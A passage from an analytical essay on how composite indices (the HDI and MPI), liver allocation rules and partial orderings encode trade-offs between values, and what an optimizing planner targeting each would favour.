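This answers the complaint that the index ranks lives in rich countries above lives in poor ones. It is a less convincing answer to Ravallion's example, in which one poor country gives up years of its own people's lives for its own income. Fleurbaey notes that economists often model the value of a life as its length multiplied by how good each year is, and the geometric mean has roughly that form. On this reading, $100 would be the income at which a further year of life is worth nothing. UNDP's reason for choosing the figure counts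 against this, because UNDP says that people in economies that poor have more than their measured income. Researchers could ask people in South Sudan whether they would give up a year of life expectancy for $37.

The geometric and arithmetic means belong to a family of formulas in which the designer can set how easily one dimension substitutes for another. This elasticity of substitution is 1 for the geometric mean and infinite for the arithmetic mean. If it were set to 2, a year of life in South Sudan would be worth about $50.

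### Sensible trade-offs and sensible rankings

Ravallion wanted UNDP to use economist Satya Chakravarty's index, a generalization of the old HDI that also allows imperfect substitution. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have clearly more sensible trade-offs but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Zambrano traces the odd trade-offs and the odd rankings to particular axioms, the formal conditions from which each index follows, and shows how to build an index without them.

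An index can pass one test and fail the other because real countries cover only some of the possible combinations of life expectancy, schooling and income, which tend to rise together. Iceland is ahead of South Sudan on all four indicators, so any positive weights will put it first, and that comparison doesn't show whether the weights are good. Pairs like Guyana and Sri Lanka do test the weights, but people have weaker intuitions about which should come first.

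This is awkward for anyone who checks a target by its results, as the engineers in Wang's example did when they tuned a car's weights until it drove acceptably. A formula can rank every existing country plausibly and still contain a trade-off rate that nobody would defend. That rate starts to matter when a system searches for new options, some of which raise income and shorten lives.

### Who sets the weights

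Sen's remark that weighting is inescapably evaluational applies to all the usual methods, though some make the evaluation harder to see.

UNDP gives health and income equal weight, which assumes that moving from the bottom to the top of the health scale matters exactly as much as moving from the bottom to the top of the income scale. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because the choice of bounds for each scale already determines much of the trade-off between health and income.

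Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. The most common one, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the indicators that captures as much of the variation between countries as possible. Indicators that move together get large weights, and one that varies independently gets a small weight. This makes sense if all the indicators are symptoms of one underlying quantity, but much less sense if capabilities are plural, since political freedom could get hardly any weight just because some rich countries lack it and some poor ones have it.

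Another approach is to ask a panel of experts to divide 100 points among the dimensions. This assumes that people who know a lot about health or economics also know how much each dimension should count, and that they understand the trade-offs their points imply. An expert who gives health a third of the points may not realize that, with UNDP's bounds and an arithmetic mean, this makes a year of life worth a tenth of income.

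Fleurbaey would rather consult the people whose lives the index describes. Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, record their health, schooling and income, and estimate how much each contributes to their satisfaction. This method assumes that satisfaction reflects what people value, which Sen has long doubted for people who have lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances. Fleurbaey thinks surveys can show how people weigh health against income within their own lives, but that how much priority to give the worse off is an ethical question that calls for reasoned deliberation.

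If people in different countries care about different things, the weights could differ too. Suppose a country has indices of 0.8 for health, 0.6 for education and 0.4 for income, and its people give health half the weight and the others a quarter each. With an arithmetic mean, it scores 0.65. A second country with 0.65 in all three dimensions gets the same score whatever its weights are, so the first country is doing as well as the second by the priorities of the first country's people. Fleurbaey uses this to answer the common objection that countries with different weights cannot be compared.

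### A system that maximized the index

UNDP uses the HDI only to describe countries. But suppose South Sudan's government had a planning system whose target was the country's HDI, and the government could afford only one of three programmes. The gains below are calculated from the 2023 figures.

| Programme | Gain, arithmetic mean | Gain, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| $40 more income per person | 0.0028 | 0.0037 |
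| One more year of life expectancy | 0.0051 | 0.0034 |
| Half a year more expected schooling | 0.0046 | 0.0051 |

For comparison, the global index rose by 0.001 in 2025 and by about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*.

The system would choose the health programme under the old formula, but under the current one it would choose schooling and rank health last. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) noticed the same tilt toward schooling and calculated that the index values extra schooling at many times its economic return. In the index, one more year of expected schooling in South Sudan would offset the loss of nearly three years of life expectancy. The schooling indicator counts years at school, whether or not children learn anything.

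The system would also have a reason to cut health care. Closing clinics would raise the score if it lowered life expectancy by a year but raised income per person by more than about $37, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Ravallion warned in 2011 that a poor country's HDI could rise while its health system collapsed, as long as the economy grew a little.

Nussbaum's thresholds would rule out some of these exchanges, but the index has no threshold for a minimally decent lifespan. The geometric mean makes the score more sensitive to a dimension as that dimension's index approaches zero, but for health this happens far too late to help. Fleurbaey calculates how strongly the score responds to the health index when the other two indices are 0.5. The response is less than nine times what it would be under an arithmetic mean until the health index falls below 0.02, which corresponds to a life expectancy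 of about 21 years.

The trade-off rate would change as South Sudan grew richer. If income reached about $4,600 per person and life expectancy stayed the same, the income and health indices would be equal, and a year of life would be worth 10 per cent of income again. A system that planned far enough ahead might therefore pursue growth first and health later. If its designer scored it only on the final year, deaths before then would not lower its score.

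A system working for the whole world would have a different fault if it maximized the sum of all countries' scores. An extra year of life expectancy adds about 0.0034 to South Sudan's score and 0.0051 to Iceland's, so the system would choose Iceland. Fleurbaey calls the unweighted sum "a very unappealing objective". One way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the logarithms of the scores instead. The year in South Sudan then counts for about 1.7 times as much as the year in Iceland.

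The index does not reflect how gains are shared within a country. An average gain of $40 per person raises South Sudan's score by the same amount whether everyone receives $40 or a few oil traders receive it all. UNDP also publishes a version that lowers the score for each dimension according to how unequally it is distributed, which reduces India's overall score by 30 per cent. A system that maximized this version would have some reason to spread the money. But UNDP adjusts each dimension separately, so the result is the same whether the poorest people also die young and miss school or these disadvantages fall on different people. To distinguish the two cases, UNDP would need a single survey covering each person's health, schooling and income, which many countries don't have.

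## The Multidimensional Poverty Index: counting people below several thresholds

Many poorer countries have household surveys that cover health, schooling and living conditions together, though usually not income. Since 2010 UNDP has used them for a second index, the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which it publishes with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre. Unlike the HDI, the MPI records which of ten basic things each individual household lacks, and counts the people who lack too many at once. Counting avoids putting a dollar value on a year of life, but it is a flawed target because it rewards a planner most for helping people who are only just poor.

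### Two cutoffs and a product

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, who developed the method, start from a gap in earlier work in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009). After researchers set a minimum for each dimension of life, they still need to decide who is poor. If falling short in one dimension is enough, most of the population may count as poor when there are many dimensions. If a person has to fall short in all of them, someone who is healthy but lacks everything else does not count as poor. Alkire and Foster add a second cutoff between these extremes.

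The steps below follow Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*:

1. Choose the indicators and a cutoff for each. A person below the cutoff is deprived in that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights sum to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the indicators in which a person is deprived. The result, *c*ᵢ for person *i*, is her deprivation score.
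4. Choose a poverty cutoff *k*. Anyone whose score is at least *k* is poor. Everyone else's score counts as zero from here on.
5. Divide the number of poor people by the population to get the incidence of poverty, *H*.
6. Average the scores of the poor to get the intensity of poverty, *A*.
7. Multiply the two: MPI = *H* × *A*.

The product equals the sum of poor people's scores divided by the total population. Because each indicator is recorded only as yes or no, the method works for things with no natural unit, such as access to electricity or type of toilet.

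### The ten indicators

The global MPI sets *k* at one third. Alkire, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, give the cutoffs, shortened here, and the weights:

| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | anyone under 70 is undernourished | 3/18 |
| Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the five years before the survey | 3/18 |
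| Years of schooling | no eligible member has completed six years | 3/18 |
| School attendance | a child of an age for classes 1 to 8 is not in school | 3/18 |
| Cooking fuel | it cooks with wood, dung, coal or another solid fuel | 1/18 |
| Sanitation | it has no improved toilet, or shares one | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | it has no safe source within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
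| Housing | the floor, roof or walls are of natural or makeshift materials | 1/18 |
| Assets | it has no car or truck, and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone and a bicycle | 1/18 |

Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight, and the indicators within each split that third equally. The data site Our World in Data explains that when a country's survey lacks an indicator, the others in the same group take over its weight. If the nutrition data are missing, for example, a child's death gets a third of the total weight, so the household counts as poor even if it lacks nothing else.

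UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion people as poor, or 18.9 per cent of the 6.3 billion in the 108 countries it covers. Just over half of them are children, and 616 million live in sub-Saharan Africa, where the rate is 51.4 per cent. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the total rose by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, the first increase since the index began. Only 13 countries had new surveys. In the other 95, UNDP updated the population estimates, which alone added 15.8 million people. Because new surveys are infrequent, an optimizer that relied on this index would often wait years to find out whether its last decision had worked.

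An invented group of four people, each from a different household, shows how the calculation works:

| Person | Deprived in | Score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Binh | school attendance, cooking fuel, housing | 5/18 | 0 |
| Carlos | nutrition, cooking fuel, drinking water, electricity | 6/18 | 6/18 |
| Dewi | all four health and education indicators, cooking fuel, sanitation, electricity, housing | 16/18 | 16/18 |

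Carlos and Dewi are poor, so *H* is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Their average score is 11/18, so *A* is 61.1 per cent. The MPI is 0.5 × 0.611 = 0.306.

### Where an optimizer would spend

Now suppose that a planning system has to make this group's MPI as low as possible and can afford only one action:

| Action | *H* | *A* | MPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 61.1% | 0.306 |
| Give Binh a clean stove | 50% | 61.1% | 0.306 |
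| Connect Dewi to electricity | 50% | 58.3% | 0.292 |
| Connect Carlos to electricity | 25% | 88.9% | 0.222 |
| Move a water pump from Dewi's street to Carlos's | 25% | 94.4% | 0.236 |

The system would connect Carlos. This would lower his score from 6/18 to 5/18, which is below the cutoff, so his whole score would be removed and the sum would fall by 6/18. Connecting Dewi, who is much worse off, would reduce the sum by only 1/18. If new connections were unavailable, the system would take Dewi's water pump and give it to Carlos. Her score would rise to 17/18, but he would no longer count as poor, so the sum would still fall by 5/18.

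The planner can lift Dewi out of poverty too, but only by removing at least 11/18 of deprivation, which takes 16/18 off the sum. The sum then falls by about 1.5 for each unit of deprivation removed, compared with 6 for Carlos. In general, getting someone with a score of *s* eighteenths just below the line reduces the sum by *s*/(*s* − 5) per unit, and this ratio shrinks as *s* grows. At equal cost, the planner therefore helps the people nearest the line first. Differences in cost could offset this, for instance if one power line would serve a whole village of people like Dewi.

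*H* alone would be a worse target. Neither connecting Dewi nor taking away her water would change it, because she is poor before and after. Alkire and Foster reject *H* as a measure because it stays the same when a poor person becomes deprived in something new. It can also rank countries misleadingly. In the 2025 data, 47.2 per cent of people in Tanzania were poor, compared with 45.1 per cent in Senegal, but poor people in Senegal had more deprivations on average, so Senegal's MPI was slightly higher (0.226, compared with 0.221). Even so, Alkire and colleagues observe that the media tend to report *H*, and a government that wants good headlines has a reason to aim at it.

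Carlos's case also shows how far the MPI is from Nussbaum's minimum. After he gets electricity, his score counts as zero even though someone in his household is still undernourished. Electricity has in effect made up for hunger, which is the kind of exchange Nussbaum rules out.

### Inside the household and below the cutoff

The surveys record some things only for some members of a household, so everyone in it gets the same score. If one member has completed six years of schooling, the whole household counts as not deprived on that indicator. This includes a woman who never went to school but lives with a brother who completed six years, and teaching her to read would not improve the index. For school attendance, a household counts as deprived if any child is out of school, so if three are out, sending two of them changes nothing until the third goes as well. Alkire and colleagues acknowledge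 that the method does not reveal differences within households and say the available data made this necessary, but it is a serious loss for a theory that treats each person as an end.

The index also doesn't measure how far someone is below an indicator's cutoff. An adult counts as undernourished if her body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is under 18.5. A woman at 18.4 and a woman at 15 count the same, so an optimizer would feed the woman at 18.4, who needs only a little more food to reach the cutoff. Each indicator creates a similar incentive to help the people just below its cutoff, in addition to the incentive created by the poverty cutoff.

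### What would repair it

Alkire and Foster offer two further measures that take depth into account. For each deprivation they calculate a gap, the shortfall as a share of the cutoff:

gap = (*z* − *x*) / *z*,

where *x* is the person's level and *z* is the cutoff. With a cutoff of six years of schooling, someone with five years has a gap of 1/6 and someone with one year has a gap of 5/6. The measure *M*₁ multiplies *H* × *A* by the average gap among poor people's deprivations, so a further year of school counts equally for both. *M*₂ uses the average squared gap instead. The further year then reduces the first person's squared gap by 1/36 and the second person's by 9/36, so it counts nine times as much for the person with less schooling.

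These measures need data in which the size of a gap is meaningful. Years of schooling qualify, but type of toilet and whether a child has died do not. A designer who wanted to use *M*₂ would have to drop many of the ten indicators or collect different data. Both measures also keep the poverty cutoff, so once a person no longer counts as poor, all her remaining gaps still drop out of the sum.

Lowering the poverty cutoff until a single deprivation is enough would remove that jump. An eighteenth would then count as an eighteenth for Binh, Carlos and Dewi alike, and the score would reach zero only when everyone was above every cutoff, which is Nussbaum's condition. Alkire and Foster think a cutoff this low often counts too many people as poor to help identify the most deprived. This matters less for an optimizer, which can use the scores to tell a person with one deprivation from a person with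 nine.

Another repair keeps the cutoff of one third but raises each poor person's score to a power before averaging. With squared scores, connecting Carlos takes 36 units off the sum and connecting Dewi takes off 31, instead of 6 and 1. With cubed scores, connecting Dewi takes off more, 721 units compared with 216 for Carlos. This needs no new data. OPHI already publishes the variance of scores among the poor, and the average squared score is *H* × (*A*² + variance). But somebody has to choose the power, which sets how much priority the worst off get. The index would also no longer be a weighted sum over indicators, because the effect of each deprivation would depend on a person's other deprivations. Governments could no longer easily see how much of their poverty comes from poor sanitation, for example.

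### Ravallion's objection

Ravallion objected to the MPI soon after it appeared, much as he had objected to the HDI. He asked how a child's death could be equivalent to a dirt floor, a wood fire and a lack of basic household goods combined. The weights imply this, since a child's death counts for 3/18 and the other three count for 1/18 each. He agreed that poverty has many dimensions but didn't think this meant it needed a single index. He preferred a separate measure for each thing that matters.

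Alkire and colleagues deny that their weights work like those of a traditional composite index such as the HDI. In the MPI, a weight applies only when a person is below a cutoff, so extra wealth above the assets cutoff can't make up for a child's undernourishment. This difference is real, but it doesn't resolve the example. Within a poor household, lacking three household goods always counts as much as one child's death, so an optimizer would choose four cheap improvements to living conditions over preventing one death.

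Their case against separate measures is stronger. Separate figures for water and schooling, like the inequality-adjusted HDI, cannot show whether the same people lack both. The MPI can, because it adds up each person's deprivations before averaging across people. But a designer can accept this argument and still reject the MPI's weights, for instance by keeping the full list of each household's deprivations and applying Wang's rule that several reasonable weightings must agree.

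Alkire and Foster regard the weights as value judgments that should be open to public debate. They also suggest testing whether results hold up under other weights. Such a test could show that one region is poorer than another whatever the weights, but a planner could not use it to choose between preventing a child's death and installing stoves, because that choice depends on the weights.

### Costa Rica's budgets

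According to OPHI's *Costa Rica MPI*, the country launched its own version of the index in October 2015 and takes the data from an annual national household survey, so the government gets results much sooner than most countries do from the global index. The Tico Times, a Costa Rican newspaper, reported that the index had 19 indicators, including employment and internet access, and that 21.8 per cent of households were poor.

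The government soon tied the index to spending. In April 2016 its council agreed to make the results one of the criteria for planning and allocating resources, according to the Multidimensional Poverty Peer Network (MPPN), which connects governments that use such indices. *The MPI as a Tool for Achieving Poverty Reduction Goals in Costa Rica* (Fernández, 2018) reports that in July 2016 President Luis Guillermo Solís directed all social ministries and institutions to use the index to measure poverty, guide resource allocation, and monitor and evaluate programmes. The directive also announced a pilot project on the 2017 budgets. For 2018, MPPN counts 18 programmes from 14 institutions that were to use the results as criteria for their budgets.

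It is less clear how much the index influenced the budget. MPPN's *Using the MPI to Determine National Budgets in Costa Rica* (2017) calls it the main criterion for institutions that run social programmes, while the council calls it "one of the criteria". Officials can follow a directive to let an index guide allocation and still divide the money largely by judgment.

In *Budget Allocation using National Multidimensional Poverty Indices*, Conconi, Hernández-Licona and Pinilla-Roncancio use Costa Rica and Mexico to discuss two ways of budgeting with such an index. One is to distribute money among regions or groups by need. The other is to set each programme a goal for reducing poverty.

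The two can conflict. A simple formula for need would divide the budget among regions in proportion to each region's total score, which is its population multiplied by its MPI. A region with a million people and an MPI of 0.10 would get five times as much as one with half a million people and an MPI of 0.04. Under this formula, Dewi would bring her region almost three times as much money as Carlos would bring his, because her score is 16/18 and his is 6/18. But officials who then had to meet a goal for reducing the MPI would do best to spend the money on people like Carlos. A goal for the share of households in poverty, the figure that made the news in Costa Rica, would give them even less reason to help Dewi. Once money depends on the survey, officials and households also have a reason to influence the answers.

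The evidence that this budgeting reduced poverty in Costa Rica is weak. The directive covered all the social ministries at once, leaving no similar ministries to compare them with, and poverty rises and falls with the economy. Comparing the 18 programmes with the rest would help only if they were otherwise alike, and a government would probably start with the programmes that suited the index best. Most of the favourable accounts come from OPHI, which helped design the index, and from MPPN, which encourages other countries to adopt one.

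## Liver allocation: choosing without a single score

Unlike the HDI and the MPI, which each produce a single number, a study of how the United States allocates donor livers produced several. The study used a computer to discard every allocation rule that another rule dominated, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

A donor liver can go to the sickest patient in the country or to a sick patient nearby. Sharing livers widely makes a patient's chances depend less on where she lives, but it also means longer journeys, higher costs and more time for the organ outside a body. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven schemes for balancing these goods:

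| Scheme | How distance affects a patient's priority |
|---|---|
| Optimized districts | Patients in the donor's district come first, with new boundaries drawn around groups of the 58 local donation areas |
| Acuity circles | Offers move outward through three circles around the donor hospital, within narrow bands of urgency for the sickest |
| Broader two-circle | The same idea with wider bands |
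| Concentric circles | Two circles and no bands |
| Population circles | Two circles, each wide enough to contain a set number of waiting patients |
| Continuous scoring | Each patient's urgency score, minus a penalty for distance |
| Binned continuous scoring | The same, with distance rounded to 50 nautical miles |

Each scheme has settings, such as the radius of a circle, and each choice of settings makes a different rule. Wang, who uses the study as a main example of a hard choice, says it simulated hundreds of rules.

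Continuous scoring shows most clearly what a setting does. It ranks most patients by

score = MELD − λ × distance,

where MELD is a standard measure of how urgently someone needs a liver and λ is the penalty per nautical mile. Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 35 and is 800 miles from the donor, and another has a score of 30 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.01, they score 27 and 29, and the nearer patient gets the liver. If λ is 0.005, they score 31 and 29.5, and the sicker patient gets it. So under this scheme a single score with a fixed trade-off rate still decides nearly every case. The researchers did without a single score only at the level above, where someone has to choose λ.

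The team simulated each rule using national records from 2010 and 2011 of who was waiting, how their condition changed and when organs arrived. They ran each rule 20 times and averaged the results. They recorded deaths, the distance and time livers travelled, the share that went by air, and how much the typical MELD score at transplant varied from area to area. A large variation means that access to a transplant depends heavily on where patients live, as when they usually have to reach 35 in one area but only 25 in another.

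The rules that no other rule dominates form the Pareto frontier, on which improving one outcome worsens another. Finding the frontier also takes some judgment, because a rule that averages one more death than another might average fewer in a different 20 runs. A planner should therefore discard a rule only if the gap is large compared with the variation between runs, which the team also reports.

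An allocation rule can be dominated when fairness means similar MELD scores but undominated when it means similar ratios of livers to patients across transplant centres. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* compares these ratios and finds that circles of a fixed radius do not even them out.

In February 2020, the United States replaced its 11-region system for allocating livers with acuity circles. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* reports criticism that the new circles ignore population, since a 150-mile circle around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while the same circle around Salt Lake City is mostly sparsely populated. Bertsimas and colleagues had included population circles among their seven schemes, so policymakers already had an alternative that addressed this problem.

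### How little dominance decides

Sen treats dominance as the natural place to start when people disagree about weights, because dominance doesn't use any. But it becomes much less useful as the number of dimensions grows.

Take two random options and *n* independent dimensions, with no ties. The first option is ahead in any one dimension with probability 1/2, so it is ahead in all of them with probability (1/2)ⁿ. The same is true of the second. The chance that either dominates the other is therefore

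2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

This is a half for two dimensions and a quarter for three. For ten, the number of capabilities on Nussbaum's list, it is 1/512, or about 0.2 per cent.

Cutting down a long list is easier than ranking two options, because an option drops out if any other option on the list dominates it. If 500 random options are compared on three independent dimensions, about 24 remain on average. With ten dimensions, about 416 remain. Dominance is a good first filter for a liver committee that cares about deaths, regional fairness and transport, but a poor one for a government that wants to promote all ten capabilities.

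Real dimensions are seldom independent. Travel distance and travel time rise together, so counting both hardly changes the frontier. Sharing livers more widely makes journeys longer, so counting both sharing and journey length leaves more rules undominated than if the two were independent. The team also reports deaths and transplants by age, gender and race, and a planner who treated each breakdown as another dimension could discard fewer rules.

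A new option sometimes beats every existing one, as Kerala's school meals did. In a separate study, members of the same team replaced MELD with a machine-learning forecast of who would die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. With the old districts unchanged, the simulations showed 418 fewer deaths a year. If transport and regional differences stayed about the same, the forecast would dominate MELD, and nobody would need to decide how to weigh deaths against transport distance.

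### Agreement across a range of weights

Sen next narrows the range of weights without settling on one set. People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that some are unreasonable. One option then counts as better than another if it scores at least as well under every acceptable weighting and higher under at least one.

Suppose one liver allocation rule scores 8 for preventing deaths and 4 for regional fairness, and another scores 5 and 7. Any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on preventing deaths is acceptable, and the remaining weight goes to fairness.

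| Rule | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| (5, 7) | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| (8.5, 4) | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| (10, 4) | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

The first two rules stay unranked because the second scores higher at a weight of 0.4 and the first scores higher at 0.6. They are still unranked after the first improves to (8.5, 4), which is the result the small-improvement test looks for. If the first improves to (10, 4), it is better than the second at every acceptable weight. Checking the two ends of the weight range is enough, because the gap between two weighted sums changes linearly with the weight.

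The narrower the range of acceptable weights, the more pairs of options the method can rank. If every weight from 0 to 1 is acceptable, it can rank pairs only by dominance, while a single acceptable weight makes it an ordinary weighted score. If the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, a range from 0.4 to 0.6 ranks about 87 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for dominance.

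Somebody still has to defend the ends of the range. A rule at (9.4, 4) cannot be ranked against (5, 7), but one at (9.6, 4) beats it, even though the difference between 9.4 and 9.6 seems unimportant. This is Broome's point about vagueness again. Still, "between 0.4 and 0.6" is much easier to defend than "exactly 0.5", and people who find the range too narrow can widen it, though that leaves more pairs unranked.

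### Equal or incomparable?

Wang argues that AI agents built as optimizers cannot detect incomparability, and calls this the Identification Problem. For example, the two liver rules are exactly equal if 0.5 is the only correct weight, but incomparable if any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. A system that uses a single score can represent the equality but not the incomparability. A system that computes the Pareto frontier lists both rules in either case, so its output doesn't show whether they are equal or incomparable.

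Whether the two rules are equally good or incomparable matters once one of them improves slightly, to (8.5, 4). If they were equally good, the improved rule is now better and the system should choose it. If they were incomparable, either choice is still reasonable. Both rules are on the frontier before and after the improvement.

One of Wang's three reasons to care is that a pluralist view of value is impossible to build into such a system. Even if all the experts agreed, with complete certainty, that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct, the agent would still need an exact weighting. Wang calls this the blockage problem and distinguishes it from moral disagreement and moral uncertainty, since these experts neither disagree nor are uncertain.

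Another reason is trust. Sartre wrote about a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the student had found the choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and Wang thinks people may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. This seems the weakest of the three reasons because, as Wang concedes, people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without asking it to notice hard ones.

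The third concerns systems that learn from people's choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked at random, or may have come to prefer it after thinking it over, and the choice looks the same in each case. Suppose people facing (8, 4) and (5, 7) toss a coin, so that half choose each. A system that fits a single weight to their choices will arrive at 0.5 and predict that most people choose (8.5, 4) over (5, 7), when they would in fact toss a coin again. It would then apply a precise weight that none of them holds to cases they were never asked about.

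A model's uncertainty about which action to take does not show that the options are incomparable, because a 50–50 split can also come from ignorance or from the options being equally good. Language models can generate text that calls a choice hard and explains why, but Wang argues that they are predicting what people would write, not choosing between options by their own objectives. That argument is less convincing for language models that book, buy and send things themselves. Wang's better argument is that studies of how language models decide generally assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent.

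The remedy is to use the group of reward models described earlier and mark a choice as hard when they disagree. This is a version of Sen's agreement rule that software can run, and it suggests that Wang overstates the Identification Problem. Every model in the group is an ordinary optimizer. Existing systems lack a step that compares several of these models and can report when they disagree.

Robust optimization also considers a range of weights, but in its usual form it picks the option whose worst score is highest. The worst score is 5.6 for (8, 4) and 5.8 for (5, 7), so it picks (5, 7). If the 8 rises to 8.6, it picks (8.6, 4) instead. It therefore ranks every pair, and a small improvement can change its choice. Wang explains the difference by saying that robust optimization is based on the assumption that one correct weighting exists but we don't know it, while the group of models is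 based on the assumption that there isn't one.

### Does a final pick bring the weights back?

In the end, somebody has to adopt one rule. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the frontier only postpones this problem. To act, a system must still pick one option from the frontier, either by an implicit weighting, which brings back the common scale; by an arbitrary choice, which gives up the claim to follow human values; or by a human decision each time, which is too slow.

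A single pick reveals very little about weights. Someone who picks (8, 4) over (5, 7) acts as if the weight on preventing deaths were at least 0.5. If she later picks (5, 7) over (8.5, 4), she acts as if it were at most about 0.46. No single weight fits both picks, although each was permissible. Some single picks fit no weight at all. For example, neither (8, 4) nor (5, 7) dominates a compromise rule at (6, 5), but at every weight at least one of those two has a higher weighted score than the compromise.

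The choice is different when it sets a standing rule. A committee that sets λ at 0.005 has fixed how many MELD points a mile is worth, and hospitals will apply that rate to every liver until the committee meets again. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022) describes a framework that all future American organ policies must use. It ranks patients by a weighted sum of medical priority, biology, access and the efficiency of placing the organ. Spizzirri is right that weighting returns in this case. But people chose the weights after seeing what each set would do to patients, which is not how UNDP arrived at its $37 for a year of life in South Sudan.

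An arbitrary choice can still respect human values, as Sen's distinction between optimizing and maximizing helps explain. Among (8, 4), (5, 7) and a poor rule at (4, 3), the first two are maximal because no option is better than either, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other. The values rule out only (4, 3), so a coin toss between the other two goes against none of them. Calling this a failure of alignment assumes that values must always give a unique answer.

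Sen uses the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. If the ass can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, meaning that no available option is better. Starving is not maximal, because either haystack is better. This answers a commenter on McCay, in *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, who objects that incommensurable values would leave people permanently paralysed because every action risks trading one value against another. People would be paralysed only if they had to find an optimal option before acting.

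The same commenter also argues that if you think two goods are probably incommensurable, but leave a small chance that there is a correct rate of exchange, you should act on your best guess at that rate. If incommensurability gives you no reason to choose either way, that small chance is all you have to go on. This is a reasonable argument for a tie-breaker, but it doesn't show that someone who breaks the tie differently makes a mistake, and if there is no correct rate, a best guess at it has no special authority.

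### Losing by a series of swaps

A more serious objection is that someone could exploit an agent with an incomplete ranking by offering it a series of swaps that leave it worse off, like the musician who moved to law and then back to a worse musical career. Suppose the agent has (8, 4) and is offered (5, 7). It can't rank the two, so it may accept. Suppose it is then offered (7.5, 4) for (5, 7). It can't rank these either, since (7.5, 4) scores 5.4 against 6.2 at one end of the range and 6.1 against 5.8 at the other. If it accepts again, it has dropped from 8 to 7.5 on preventing deaths, and its other score is still 4. More swaps like these could lower its scores further.

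Broome's answer works here too: having turned down (8, 4), the agent refuses anything worse, including (7.5, 4).

An agent can always follow this rule. Suppose its current option is no worse than any it has turned down, and a new offer arrives.

- If the offer is worse than something it turned down, it refuses. What it holds cannot be worse than the offer, because it would then also be worse than the earlier option.
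- If the offer is worse than what it holds, it refuses.
- In any other case it may accept, and it should if the offer is better.

In each case it again holds something no worse than anything it has turned down, so no series of swaps can bring it to an option worse than one it had before. If it knows all the offers in advance, it can compare where each plan ends and never choose one that ends at (7.5, 4).

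This protection makes the system harder to predict from its values alone, because two agents with identical values and options may behave differently if one of them once held (8, 4), though people bound by their past choices behave the same way. The rule also works only if the record survives. Public bodies change their members and forget their reasons, so a transplant committee that moved from one policy to another and back could end up with a slightly worse version of the first. A published frontier guards against this because the old policy and its results stay on the chart.

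The argument also covers only swaps between options with known results. When results are uncertain, an agent has to decide how to average them, and an incomplete ranking makes that harder.

### Eckersley's case for leaving comparisons open

So far, the ranking has been incomplete because the weights are not exact. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives another reason: in some areas, every complete ranking breaks a principle that almost everyone accepts. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes.

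The examples come from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. One of the simplest uses four conditions:

1. Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
2. Making everyone happier and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
3. If the worse-off group in an unequal population is large enough, an equal population of the same total size, at a level between the two groups, is at least as good.
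4. Of two equal populations of the same size, the happier one is better.

The argument starts with the very happy people in condition 1. Making them a little happier and adding an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living is no worse, by condition 2. Sharing welfare equally, at a level still barely above zero, is at least as good again, by condition 3. Raising everyone's welfare very slightly then makes the result better, by condition 4. But by condition 1, the original population is at least as good as this final one, so the original would have to be better than itself.

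Eckersley proves that if a partial ordering avoids a circular conflict like this one by leaving comparisons open, it must leave at least two open. If only one were open, the other comparisons would settle it by transitivity.

The second result applies to a system that gives probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that A is better than B. If there are *n* conditions in the circle, at least one has a chance of 1/*n* or more of being broken. This is because every complete ranking breaks at least one condition, so the chances of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and they cannot all be less than 1/*n*. For the four conditions above, 1/*n* is 25 per cent.

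Philosophers who work on these problems often give up one of the conditions instead. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which condition to drop. This is sensible advice about machines, but it doesn't show that the true ranking is incomplete.

It is also unclear how widely the theorems apply. The liver rules involve a difficult trade-off but no circular ranking, and a weighted score ranks them without contradiction. Eckersley expects similar impossibility results for freedom, knowledge and fairness, and thinks population ethics has more of them because economists have been modelling welfare for over a century. Nobody has yet shown that a circular ranking exists for capabilities.

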